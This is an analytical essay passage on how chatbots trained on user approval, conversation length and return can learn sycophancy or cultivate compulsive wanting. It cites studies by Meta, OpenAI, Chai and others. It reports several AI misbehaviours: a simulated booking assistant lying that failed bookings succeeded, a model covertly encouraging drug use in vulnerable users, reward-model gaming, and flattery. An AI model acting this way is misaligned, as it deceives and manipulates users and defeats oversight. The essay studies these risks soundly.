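In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's AI chatbot on heart reactions, which users could leave by holding a finger on an answer. Users left hearts on about 0.1% of messages, often to end a conversation warmly.

Before choosing hearts, the team checked which reactions on a new user's first day were associated with activity between days 8 and 14. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of answers with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of return, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. So the team trained on approval, but chose hearts partly because they predicted return.

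They then trained a reward model on a million examples, 100,000 of them with hearts, to predict whether an answer would get one. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried each version. But it was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and the researchers thought it useful mainly for improving tone.

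Finally, they trained three versions of the chatbot using three reward models. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3 in every version, and only the weight on hearts varied. They randomly assigned each user to one version, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from real users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
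| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million answers. Under the standard rule for reward models, the 0.25-point loss in helpfulness means that people would prefer a typical baseline answer to a typical aggressive one about 56% of the time. Han and colleagues write in their introduction that hearts rose by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which describes the moderate version better than the aggressive one.

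The answers became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but hardly changed in length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. If approval training cultivates wants, these are the conversations to examine first.

### The chatbot that kept saying goodbye

In the training data, answers that contained "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive a heart. The aggressive version learned this pattern and overused phrases like "bye, sending love!". When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. In another example, an answer that scored well on predicted hearts replied to a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

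This is nearly the opposite of what Chen and Hiniker's participants described, which was companions that ended almost every turn with a question. It is also the opposite of the teaser that kept people from leaving in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments. Training on conversation length would have penalised the goodbye trick. Training on approval can therefore favour different behaviour from training on engagement, and can even make a chatbot easier to leave.

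The trick also shows a problem with choosing a signal because it predicts whether users will return. Contented users probably leave more hearts and also come back more often, so a chatbot that collects more hearts may not bring more people back. Han and colleagues give no return rates for their three versions.

A rough calculation suggests that any gain from the hearts themselves would be tiny. Ten percentage points more hearts went with 8% higher odds of return, but the aggressive version raised hearts by only 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused users to return at that rate, the odds would rise by about 0.02%. The real effect could be larger, because every user sees the cheerful tone but few press the heart. It could also be negative, if users tire of a chatbot that keeps suggesting they leave.

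### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The flattering update to GPT-4o was approval training on a much larger scale. The fullest account of the decision to launch it is a New York Times investigation by Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries, which Khaleej Times republished.

By April 2025, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI. The candidate model that stood out in the A/B tests, known internally as HH, had the highest daily return rate. Users also preferred its answers, so it isn't clear how much the return rate alone counted in its favour.

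Model Behavior, the team that looks after ChatGPT's tone, found that HH did too much to keep conversations going and was too extravagant in its praise. Staff opened a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. HH's metrics looked good, and the company released it over 24 and 25 April.

Complaints began right away. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot answered that it had potential. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and it later began restoring the previous version. Its teams concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

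The version OpenAI restored, called GG, dated from late March. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding.

This episode is a poor example of wanting that builds up slowly, because people objected within two days. More likely, users enjoy a single flattering answer but get irritated after many. Ratings of single answers would capture the enjoyment but miss most of the irritation. The loudest critics may also have been unusual, and the average user might have kept liking HH.

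OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", and it made problems with a model's behaviour a reason to block a launch. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), the company reported that it had changed how it used feedback and was trying to measure usefulness over a longer period. It said it still tracked whether users returned daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to", but wanting can also bring people back.

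That August, the company replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which validated users less, and some users felt they had lost a friend. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

According to Fortune (2026), 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, or perhaps 100,000 people, were still using GPT-4o every day when OpenAI set 13 February 2026 as the date for retiring it altogether. Many of those who protested found the newer model cold. They evidently still liked GPT-4o, which fits ordinary attachment better than wanting without liking.

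### Whether agreement makes people want to return

HH differed from the other candidates in many ways, so OpenAI's tests can't show that flattery brought users back. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied agreement on its own. The 11 language models it tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models were also given 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had ruled against the writer every time, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

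They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives over eight turns with a model that did one or the other.

On seven-point scales, people who talked to the endorsing model felt 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. They rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and rated themselves 13% more likely to return to it with similar questions.

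Agreement raised both approval and the intention to return, so training on either signal would push the chatbot in the same direction, unlike with the goodbye trick. But intending to ask again is quite different from feeling a pull triggered by a cue. People who think they got good advice have a sensible reason to return, and participants frequently called the endorsing model objective, fair or honest. They seem to have misjudged what the advice was worth, which makes this more a problem of valuing than of wanting.

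One of the experiments also varied whether the reply was warm or machine-like, but warmth had no detectable effect on the intention to return. Agreement may therefore explain some of the friendlier models' pull in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues. However, participants in this experiment read only one reply, and warmth may take longer to have an effect.

Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral reply for comparison, because readers often took neutral replies as agreement. Part of the difference could therefore come from people avoiding a chatbot that had scolded them.

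### How training enlarges a small bias

If people slightly prefer agreement, training can turn that preference into a strong habit of agreeing in the model. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analysed this mathematically for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual procedure, in which a reward model scores answers. In an idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Here *r* is the answer's score, and β sets how hard training pushes toward high scores.

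Take a simple case in which all answers that agree with a user's false belief have one score and all answers that correct it have another. If the model agreed with a share *p* of such beliefs before training, afterwards it agrees with

p_new = p · e^(βΔ) / (p · e^(βΔ) + 1 − p),

where Δ is the agreeing answers' lead in score.

Suppose the model starts by agreeing 30% of the time, and people prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons. Under the standard rule for reward models, agreeing then earns a reward that is higher by Δ = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41. With gentle training (β = 1), the model ends up agreeing 39% of the time. With harder training (β = 5), it agrees 76% of the time, even though the raters still prefer the agreeing answer in only 60% of comparisons.

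The formula also works in the other direction, so if people prefer corrections, training makes the model less sycophantic. To test which answers real reward models score higher, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user pushed for a wrong answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. On these questions, choosing the top-scoring answer from larger sets made sycophancy more common, and on the rest it made sycophancy less common.

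For most factual questions, then, training on preferences should help. It is less clear whether this holds for emotional conversations, which often have no correct answer for a reward model to favour. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who asked the question rates the answer, because people like to see their mistaken beliefs confirmed. This is the situation when users rate replies with hearts and thumbs.

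### A vulnerable two per cent

Average ratings can hide a small group who respond to a chatbot differently, and Robinson and Berridge's theory is about such a minority. In 2024 Williams and colleagues tested whether training on users' approval could lead a model to find such a group. Simulated users rated Llama-3-8B, a small language model, over repeated rounds of training. The four settings were conversations about trying something harmful, therapy-like conversations, travel and other bookings, and political questions.

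Within a few rounds, the model in the therapy setting was encouraging users who felt tempted by drugs or violence. The booking assistant told users their booking had gone through, even though its tool always failed. The model in the political setting agreed with users however extreme their views were.

The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of the users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from hints about their character and to encourage them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not change.

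Attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data, even as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce harmful behaviour but improved the test scores, making the model look safer than it was. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations before each round of training often helped, but the booking assistant learned to talk users out of booking once it could no longer gain from lying. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes mixed results from training against manipulation in general, and warns that training for truthful answers can accidentally reward subtler deception.

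The experimenters decided what the vulnerable users would reward, so the result shows what training can find but doesn't show how common such users are. The signal would also be weaker in a real product. If 2% of Meta's users were vulnerable and left hearts as often as everyone else, they would have left about 2,000 of the 100,000 hearts in the training data, which may or may not be enough for a reward model to learn their habits.

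### Ratings from real conversations

A later paper, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), analysed more than 500,000 conversations that real users had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A language model flagged the conversations in which Claude might distort the user's picture of reality, make moral judgements for them or take over personal decisions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

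The pattern changed when there were signs that users had acted against their own values. For example, some people sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to complain that "it wasn't me". These conversations got far fewer thumbs-up than average, which suggests that approval can reflect a response's later effects if they appear before the user rates it. But the comparison is partly circular, because the language model identified these conversations largely by users' expressions of regret, and someone who has just expressed regret is unlikely to press thumbs-up.

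Users who had come to believe something false still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know it was false. A cultivated want may be more like the false belief than the regretted message, because a user who thinks the want is their own has no reason to rate the chatbot lower for it.

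## Training and selecting on conversation length and return

Few users rate answers, but every user leaves a record of whether they replied and whether they opened the app again the next day. These records give developers far more data than approval ratings do, at no extra cost, and reflect wanting more directly.

### Chai's label for an engaging answer

Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained a reward model on what these people did. An answer counted as engaging if the user sent at least *K* more messages after it. With *K* = 2, which worked best, the last two answers in every conversation counted as unengaging, even if the user stopped for an unrelated reason such as going to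 bed.

The reward model learned to predict this label from up to 24 million examples. For each user message, the chatbot drafted four answers and the app showed the one the reward model scored highest. This method, called best-of-N selection, leaves the chatbot itself unchanged. Drafting 16 answers instead of four made conversations about 14% longer, but it cost more to run and risked delays. Each extra second of waiting shortened conversations by about 3%.

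The paper's abstract reports conversations up to 70% longer and retention more than 30% higher. The largest gain in length in the body of the paper is 54%, and part of that came from switching to a different chatbot. Some results have an "X" in place of a number, so the 70% is best treated as uncertain. The retention figure has better support because it comes from a 30-day experiment in which new users got either no reward model or one of three, each trained on a different label.

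| The reward model favoured answers that | Conversation length | Answers users asked to have rewritten | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the conversation going | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| Users did not ask to have rewritten | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Did both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

All the changes are relative to having no reward model. If 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30% gain would raise that share to 13%.

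The abstract attributes the gain in retention to longer conversations, but the version with the longest conversations had the smallest gain in retention. Avoiding answers that people wanted rewritten raised retention about twice as much, although the margin of error of about 4.5 points on each figure leaves the exact ratio unclear. A request for a rewrite is a sign of dislike, so the simplest explanation is that people came back out of ordinary liking, because the chatbot gave them fewer bad answers. But Chai did not track its users' enjoyment over the month, so some of the gain could also have come from wanting.

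The length measure also leaves out the heaviest use. On one day in October 2022, half of Chai's conversations had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. A few very long conversations can make an average meaningless, so Irvine and colleagues counted only conversations of up to 100 messages. The cutoff is statistically sensible, but if a vulnerable minority was becoming sensitized, its longest conversations would not have appeared in the average.

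### What keeps people replying

Selecting a chatbot's answers for how likely users are to reply can make it less pleasant. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used millions of messages from BlenderBot, an earlier Meta chatbot. They had it draft 20 answers at a time, and a second model picked the one most likely to get a particular reaction.

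When the second model picked the answers most likely to get any reply at all, the share of controversial answers rose from 17% to 24.5%, and the share of unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%. Human judges liked these answers no better than the originals. When it picked the answers most likely to get a joyful reply of at least five words, only 8.5% were controversial, and the judges preferred them. Pang and colleagues suggest that selecting for any reply may have favored answers that provoked people into writing back. De Freitas and colleagues' farewell experiments likewise found that anger made people send more messages, though anger seems unlikely to build a lasting want.

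Romance is a more plausible way. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the chat logs of people whose conversations with chatbots had fed delusions. A message expressing romantic interest, from either side, predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. People who are already absorbed may both declare love and keep talking, so this doesn't show that romance prolonged the conversations. But a reward model trained to predict continuation learns from correlations, so it would probably score romantic answers higher whether or not they caused anyone to stay.

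### Fifteen versions of Meta's characters

Meta lets people create AI characters and talk to them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. According to *CharacterFlywheel*, Meta's engineers built 15 versions of the underlying model between January 2024 and April 2025, seven of them before the public launch in July 2024. Their stated goal was to increase engagement.

For each new version, the team sampled recent conversations and had trained annotators choose the more engaging of two answers. A reward model trained on these choices supplied the main reward. Other models predicted how users would react. The team ended up using two, one that predicted whether the user would reply within ten minutes and one that predicted whether they would give a thumbs-up.

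These two predictions helped select training data. The current models wrote several answers to a real user's message, the team kept the best-scoring answer if its score was high enough, and the next version learned to imitate it. Continuation therefore influenced the chatbot only indirectly. The team then trained the model further with reinforcement learning on the annotators' preferences.

Finally, a week-long A/B test compared the new version with the old one on two measures. *Breadth* is the share of periods in the week (presumably days) in which a user was active, averaged over all users, so it roughly measures how often users return. *Depth* is the average amount of use among people who used the product at all. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch did better than their predecessors. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth, for version 14, and 19.4% in depth.

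Depth can rise without anyone using the chatbot more. Suppose one user sends 10 messages a week and another sends 50, for an average of 30. If a new version drives the first user away, the average rises to 50. Breadth rose along with depth in Meta's most successful versions, so a loss of light users probably doesn't explain the rise in depth. Still, the averages could have risen because most people chatted slightly more or because a few chatted much more.

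Some of the gains have innocent explanations. Letting characters make pictures on request raised breadth by 1.7%. The characters also broke the instructions people had written for them less often, 5.8% of the time in version 8 compared with 26.6% in version 2. People presumably enjoy a character more when it behaves as they designed it to.

### The failure of version 12

Version 12 raised breadth by only 0.05% and lowered depth by 2.9%. Before its release, the reward model had scored its answers to messages from real users higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, whereas successful versions usually won between 50 and 65% of the time. On messages from Meta's internal testers, however, it won only 43.7% of the time. The chatbot had learned to raise its reward model scores in ways that did not work on people, and it was also using far more emojis. The team now treats a win rate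 above 65% as a warning.

This experience, together with flaws in the user signals, persuaded the team not to use those signals as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. Some of the flaws concern when people press thumbs-up, and another is that the proportion of positive signals differs greatly between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and requests for pictures. A model can therefore predict the signal by recognising the type of conversation, without judging the answer. If romantic role-play gets more positive signals, a chatbot trained directly on such predictions might learn to steer people toward it, though *CharacterFlywheel* doesn't report which of the two types gets more.

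Meta's engineers limited the role of continuation because it was easy to game, and they encourage more research into using such signals fully. They give no sign of worrying about creating wants. The paper says the product centres on entertainment, social connection and wellbeing, but it reports no measure of users' satisfaction or wellbeing. Its other measures, such as tone, refusals and test scores, describe the chatbot's answers. The A/B test caught version 12 because engagement fell, so a version that raised engagement but made conversations less enjoyable would have passed.

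### Training for return

Return is harder to train on than continuation, because a single answer rarely determines whether someone comes back next week. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues faced this problem with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by their company, Slingshot AI, in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026). They trained a model to predict 25 kinds of user behaviour, including return within one, three and seven days. They then tried selecting answers for different combinations of these behaviours, using simulated users who continued 1,500 real conversations.

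Selecting for return alone raised predicted return by 0.78 percentage points, about half the 1.54 points gained by selecting for a mix of 26 predictions. Selecting only for the user's agreement with the chatbot raised it by 1.47 points. Selecting for long messages from the user lowered predicted return and increased signs of distress. These are predictions about simulated people, and in 43 earlier comparisons, the simulated change matched the direction of the change in real retention only 65% of the time. Still, they suggest that a developer who wants users to return will be tempted to train on a quicker signal, and that users' agreement with the chatbot is an effective substitute.

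Recommender systems also train on substitutes. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) defines the ideal goal as whether a user comes back within a set time, but trains instead on what the user does soon after a recommendation.

Zhu and colleagues also ran a three-week test of a chatbot trained on the mix, with about 6,700 real users in each group. The share who returned within seven days rose by 2.6 percentage points, while sessions became 19% shorter. The total time people spent did not clearly change. Users also expressed more positive feelings and more insight into their problems, but not more distress.

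This result is fairly encouraging for a system trained partly on whether users returned. But users also agreed with and praised the chatbot more, and the researchers did not measure depression, because questionnaires are hard to administer at that scale. More frequent, shorter visits could mean that people were getting quick help when they needed it, or that they had begun to check the app compulsively.

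### Selecting for return before launch

Meta can also estimate engagement before any user sees a new model. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, trained a model to predict whether a user would come back within six hours. They combined its predictions with other information to forecast the results of week-long A/B tests on a tool-using assistant. Meta uses the forecasts to decide which model versions and standing instructions to test on users.

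In 113 comparisons made after the team had finalized its formula, the forecast never predicted a clear rise where there was a clear fall, or the reverse. The return predictions alone made that mistake 31 times. Most of the improvement came from including in the formula whether one model belonged to a more capable class than the other. Between models of the same class, the formula did little or no better than the return predictions alone.

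Forecasts that don't use real traffic could strengthen the outer loop that Krueger and colleagues studied, because a company that can score hundreds of candidates selects much more strongly than one that tests a handful. A forecast based on single answers would probably still miss wanting that takes weeks to develop.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that engagement is not welfare, and that their six-hour label can't show whether people return because the assistant helped or because it didn't. This is an obvious problem for an assistant that does tasks, since someone who got a good answer may have no reason to come back that day.

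### How the time horizon matters

It seems natural to fix these problems by looking further ahead. Sometimes that works. Suppose a chatbot promises something exciting tomorrow and then disappoints, which raises the chance of a visit by 0.04 on the first day and lowers it by 0.01 on every later day. (These numbers are invented.) Over *H* days, the change in the expected number of visits per user is

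0.04 − 0.01 × (H − 1).

After three days the trick is still ahead by 0.02 visits, but after 30 days it has lost 0.25, so a longer test reveals the loss.

Suppose that a companion breaks off its stories in the middle. This annoys people at first, lowering the chance of a visit by 0.04 on the first day, but it also makes them want to come back, raising the chance by 0.01 on every later day. The habit lowers expected visits by 0.02 over three days, makes no difference over five, and adds 0.25 visits over 30. A developer who relied on a three-day test would drop the habit, but one who relied on a 30-day test would keep it and go on cultivating the want.

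Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that both effects are general. A longer horizon can reveal the drawbacks of influencing someone, but it also allows slower kinds of influence and gives them time to increase reward. They prove a result for a simple case in which a system can permanently change a person's preferences once. If the average long-run reward is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that maximises total reward will make the change whenever its horizon is long enough. The reward at each moment depends on the person's preferences at that moment, so their earlier objections count for less and less.

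In one of their examples, influencing the user is worthwhile for a system that plans 6 to 15 steps ahead, but not for one that plans fewer or more, so no planning horizon is safe for every kind of influence. They also mention that YouTube began to plan further ahead partly to discourage clickbait, and warn that longer planning could let a recommender discover ways to form addictions. Whether real recommenders have done so is an open question. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) adds that slow manipulation would probably be harder to detect.

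Meta's tests lasted a week and Chai's lasted a month. A week-long test would have missed much of the decline in the friendly models' appeal that Kirk and colleagues measured over four weeks. It would also have left less time for wanting that builds slowly to increase use.

### Late satisfaction and late return

A developer could still measure after a month but ask people whether they had enjoyed the conversations or found them worthwhile, instead of counting whether they came back. The two measures agree when wanting and liking rise together, but if wanting grows while liking falls, a longer horizon makes the chatbot look better on return and worse on satisfaction, as happened with the two invented assistants. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, late ratings would have reduced the friendly models' advantage but not reversed it.

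The measure has to include people who have left, because otherwise driving dissatisfied users away would raise a chatbot's score. Suppose 40 of 100 users quit and would rate the chatbot 2 out of 10, while the other 60 rate it 8. A survey of current users would give an average of 8, but the average across all 100 is 5.6.

Even a complete survey relies on answers from people whom the chatbot may have changed. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat better. The assistant has learned to maximise her future satisfaction, so it soothes her worries about her health and supports her bad diet, and she ends up truly satisfied. They argue that judging only by a person's final preferences gives a system even more freedom to influence people than adding up their satisfaction along the way, because earlier objections don't count. Judging a system by late satisfaction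 therefore discourages it from creating wants that outgrow enjoyment, but not wants that the user comes to approve of.

It is also as slow a signal as return. A developer who collected one answer per user per month would probably train a model to predict that answer from quicker signals, and could end up rewarding agreement again, as in the simulations with Ash.

### Learning from one user, and acting for them

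Chai and Meta trained one system for everybody. A chatbot that learned separately from each person could discover what works on that person, including someone unusually vulnerable. But return is a very slow teacher for this. Suppose that one manner brings a particular user back on 60% of days and another on 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the chatbot would need about

7.84 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 384 days

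with each manner, or about two years in total. It could learn faster by pooling data from similar users.

A system can learn much faster from continuation, because every message supplies data. *AURA* (2025) describes a survey chatbot that adapts to each respondent within about 10 to 15 exchanges. Its reward depends on how long, personal, emotional and specific the replies are. It got more engaged replies within a session, which shows that rapid learning from one person is feasible. But getting someone to say more in a survey is very different from making them want another conversation. A companion chatbot trained the same way might learn to draw out confessions every evening, though this is only a guess.

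Agents can also influence whether users return through the actions they take. An agent that manages someone's email could leave a task half finished or send updates that need a reply. It could also do so much that the person can no longer manage without it, but people can rely on an agent without craving it, just as they rely on an accountant.

Whether training would encourage an agent to cultivate wanting depends on the reward signal. If a booking agent is rewarded when an independent check shows that it booked the right flight, it gains nothing from making the user want the flight more. If the reward depends on the user's own impression, the agent can gain by deceiving them, as the simulated booking assistant in the study by Williams and colleagues did. The assistant that Li and colleagues studied can use tools, so developers have already selected for user return in systems that do more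 than talk. But its developers measured engagement, not wanting, so the case that agents cultivate wants rests almost entirely on inference.

### Ranking the signals

Return ranks first because it rewards wanting of any origin, over the weeks in which wanting might build. It is hard to train on directly, so its main danger is probably that companies use it to choose which version to launch. Continuation ranks second because much of what it favours, such as provocation, may no longer attract users by the next day. Approval ranks third because users usually have to like a response at least a little at the time to approve of it. This order is a judgement, since none of these studies trained the same chatbot on each signal and compared its users' wanting.

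| Signal, from strongest to weakest push toward a cultivated want | Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Return | A mix of signals that included return brought more of Ash's users back, in shorter sessions (Zhu and colleagues) | Rewards any lasting pull, with or without enjoyment, especially over long horizons |
| Continuation | Longer conversations and a smaller gain in retention (Irvine and colleagues); more controversial answers (Pang and colleagues) | Favours teasers, questions and romance, some of which may build a want that lasts |
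| Single-answer approval | Agreement raised ratings and the intention to return (Cheng and colleagues); training on hearts produced early goodbyes (Han and colleagues) | Favours wants that begin with pleasure or flattery, and misses a later fall in enjoyment |
| Delayed satisfaction | The friendly models' lead shrank over a month but did not vanish (Kirk and colleagues) | Works against wants that outgrow enjoyment, unless the chatbot has changed the user's standards |
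| Task success | A simulated booking assistant lied when users' ratings decided its reward (Williams and colleagues) | Gives little reason to build a want if someone other than the user checks the result |

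## Why choices alone cannot separate a created want from a value

A developer may not be able to tell from visit records alone which users come back because they enjoy the conversations or think them worthwhile, and which come back because the chatbot has made them want the next one. Two people can leave identical records for these different reasons, and then a longer record doesn't help. This is a problem of *identifiability*, which is whether the available data could in principle single out one explanation among several.

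### Two users with identical records

After *n* sessions, a user of the invented hooking assistant had a liking of L = 8 − 0.2n and a wanting of W = n. Now suppose that a second user of the same assistant simply comes to enjoy it more, so that L = 8 + 0.2n, while W stays at 0. The earlier rule for the chance of return, P = 0.1 + 0.05L + 0.02W, gives

first user: 0.1 + 0.05 × (8 − 0.2n) + 0.02n = 0.5 + 0.01n

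second user: 0.1 + 0.05 × (8 + 0.2n) + 0 = 0.5 + 0.01n.

Both users start with a 50% chance of returning and reach 70% after 20 sessions. By then, the first user's liking for the assistant is 4 and the second user's is 12.

Data from a million users of each kind would only give a more precise estimate of the line 0.5 + 0.01n. A return rate of 0.70 requires that 0.05L + 0.02W equal 0.6, and many values of L and W satisfy that, including a mixed case where L = 8 and W = 10. A real developer wouldn't know the weights 0.05 and 0.02 either.

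The match is exact because the numbers were picked to make it so. Real users would also differ in when and how much they write, and some of those differences probably correlate with enjoyment. But to learn which ones do, a developer needs to know how much some users enjoy the system from another source, such as satisfaction ratings.

On social media, too, watch time alone can't distinguish genuine engagement from compulsive viewing, according to *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (2026). *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) compared 107 TikTok users' answers to an addiction questionnaire with their viewing records. The group with the highest scores watched for longer on average. Yet 11 people in that group reported a strong attachment to TikTok while watching for less than about 50 minutes a day, and three watched for more than about 87 minutes without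 reporting one. The questionnaire doesn't measure wanting as such, but viewing time was a poor guide to how attached these people felt.

### Any behaviour fits any preference

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the difficulty is general. They describe a person by a *reward function* R, which scores every action in every situation and stands for what the person prefers, and a *planner* p, which turns those preferences into behaviour and contains all the person's good sense and biases. Together they produce a *policy* π, a complete list of what the person does in each situation:

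p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the person's policy, π, perfectly and can predict everything the person will do. Even then, the observer can't infer the person's preferences, R. For any behaviour and any set of preferences, some planner would turn those preferences into that behaviour, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the preferences are.

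Suppose someone opens a companion app every night at eleven. They may prefer this to anything else they could do at that moment, and act on that preference. They may have no preferences and open it mechanically. Or they may prefer to do anything else, but always do the opposite of what they prefer. All three explanations predict every visit. If a helper has to act without knowing which preferences are real, then whatever it does, the loss could be at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

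The last two explanations are absurd, and the usual way to reject them would be Occam's razor, the rule that simpler explanations are more likely. A *simplicity prior* makes the rule precise by giving more weight to explanations that a short computer program can describe. But the absurd explanations are very simple. Each needs only a very short rule and a description of the behaviour, which any explanation must contain in some form. A sensible explanation might be that the person values the company but stays up later than they intend. This probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify how much they value the company, how badly they misjudge the time and what makes the misjudgement worse.

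Favouring simplicity also fails to separate a sensible explanation from its opposite. If we reverse every preference and also reverse the planner, so that it pursues whatever scores lowest, the two reversals cancel and the behaviour stays the same. The reversals add almost nothing to the length of the program, so saying that a person loves the chatbot and pursues it is about as simple an explanation as saying that they loathe it and pursue it by mistake.

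The argument about opposites is firmer than the claim that sensible explanations need longer programs, which is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support the conjecture by pointing out that people disagree about what is rational and that nobody has found a simple recipe for rationality. A program's length also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language that made the sensible explanation shortest. The proofs apply to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, as ordinary ones can.

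### Assumptions that rescue the inference

People can infer each other's preferences because they share what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Because of these beliefs, nobody who sees a man walk into a glass door concludes that he wanted to. The beliefs can't come from observing behaviour alone.

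Another option is to look at how a person reaches a decision. In an example from the same paper, Alice calls a bet at poker. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent, whose confidence has convinced her that she will lose. She takes the same action in both cases, but the steps in her reasoning differ. Researchers who scanned the brains of Parkinson's patients were attempting something similar, although interpreting a scan also requires assumptions about what the activity means.

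Kőszegi and Rabin show in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* that, with a modest assumption, choices can reveal both a preference and a mistake. After seeing a coin land heads three times in a row, a woman prefers a bet that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails to one that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails. After three tails she leans the other way, and when she has seen no flips she takes the bet with the larger total. If we assume she cares about the money and not about how the coin lands, she must believe that a run of heads makes tails more likely.

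An observer who knows she makes this mistake can correct for it. After three more heads, she is offered two bets. One gives her five oranges on heads and five apples on tails, and the other gives her four apples on heads and four oranges on tails. She chooses the second. Since she expects tails, she apparently prefers oranges, although this bet gives her no better chance of getting them.

Kőszegi and Rabin suggest treating addiction similarly. They cite an experiment in which long-term heroin addicts put a price on a future dose of a heroin substitute. Those who had recently had a dose offered less for the same future dose than those who were going without. If its worth doesn't depend on today's craving, at least one group misjudged it. A chatbot company could compare what people will pay for next month's subscription just after a teaser with what they will pay at a quiet moment. A large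 gap would suggest that the teaser distorts their judgement, but only if next month's conversations are worth the same in both cases.

### Rational addiction and cue-triggered mistakes

Economists have argued about a similar tie for decades, mostly over drugs and cigarettes. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) propose that addicts have stable preferences and plan ahead. Past use builds up a stock *S*, which they call consumption capital. In its basic form,

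change in S = c − δS,

where *c* is current use and δ is the rate at which the effects of past use fade. A person is addicted if using more now leads them to use more later. This happens when a larger stock makes further use more attractive by more than it raises the future cost. By this definition people can be addicted to jogging, religion or music, and some addictions are good for them.

The second invented user fits this theory well, because each session makes the next one better. The first user's falling enjoyment is also consistent with it, because in a harmful addiction the stock lowers a person's satisfaction overall while raising the benefit of using more. Suppose an evening with the companion used to be worth 8 and is now worth 4, while an evening without it has gone from 5 to 0. Enjoyment has halved, but the gain from opening the app has risen from 3 to 4. So even with perfect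 data on enjoyment, the developer couldn't prove that the first user is making a mistake without also knowing how the evenings without the companion felt.

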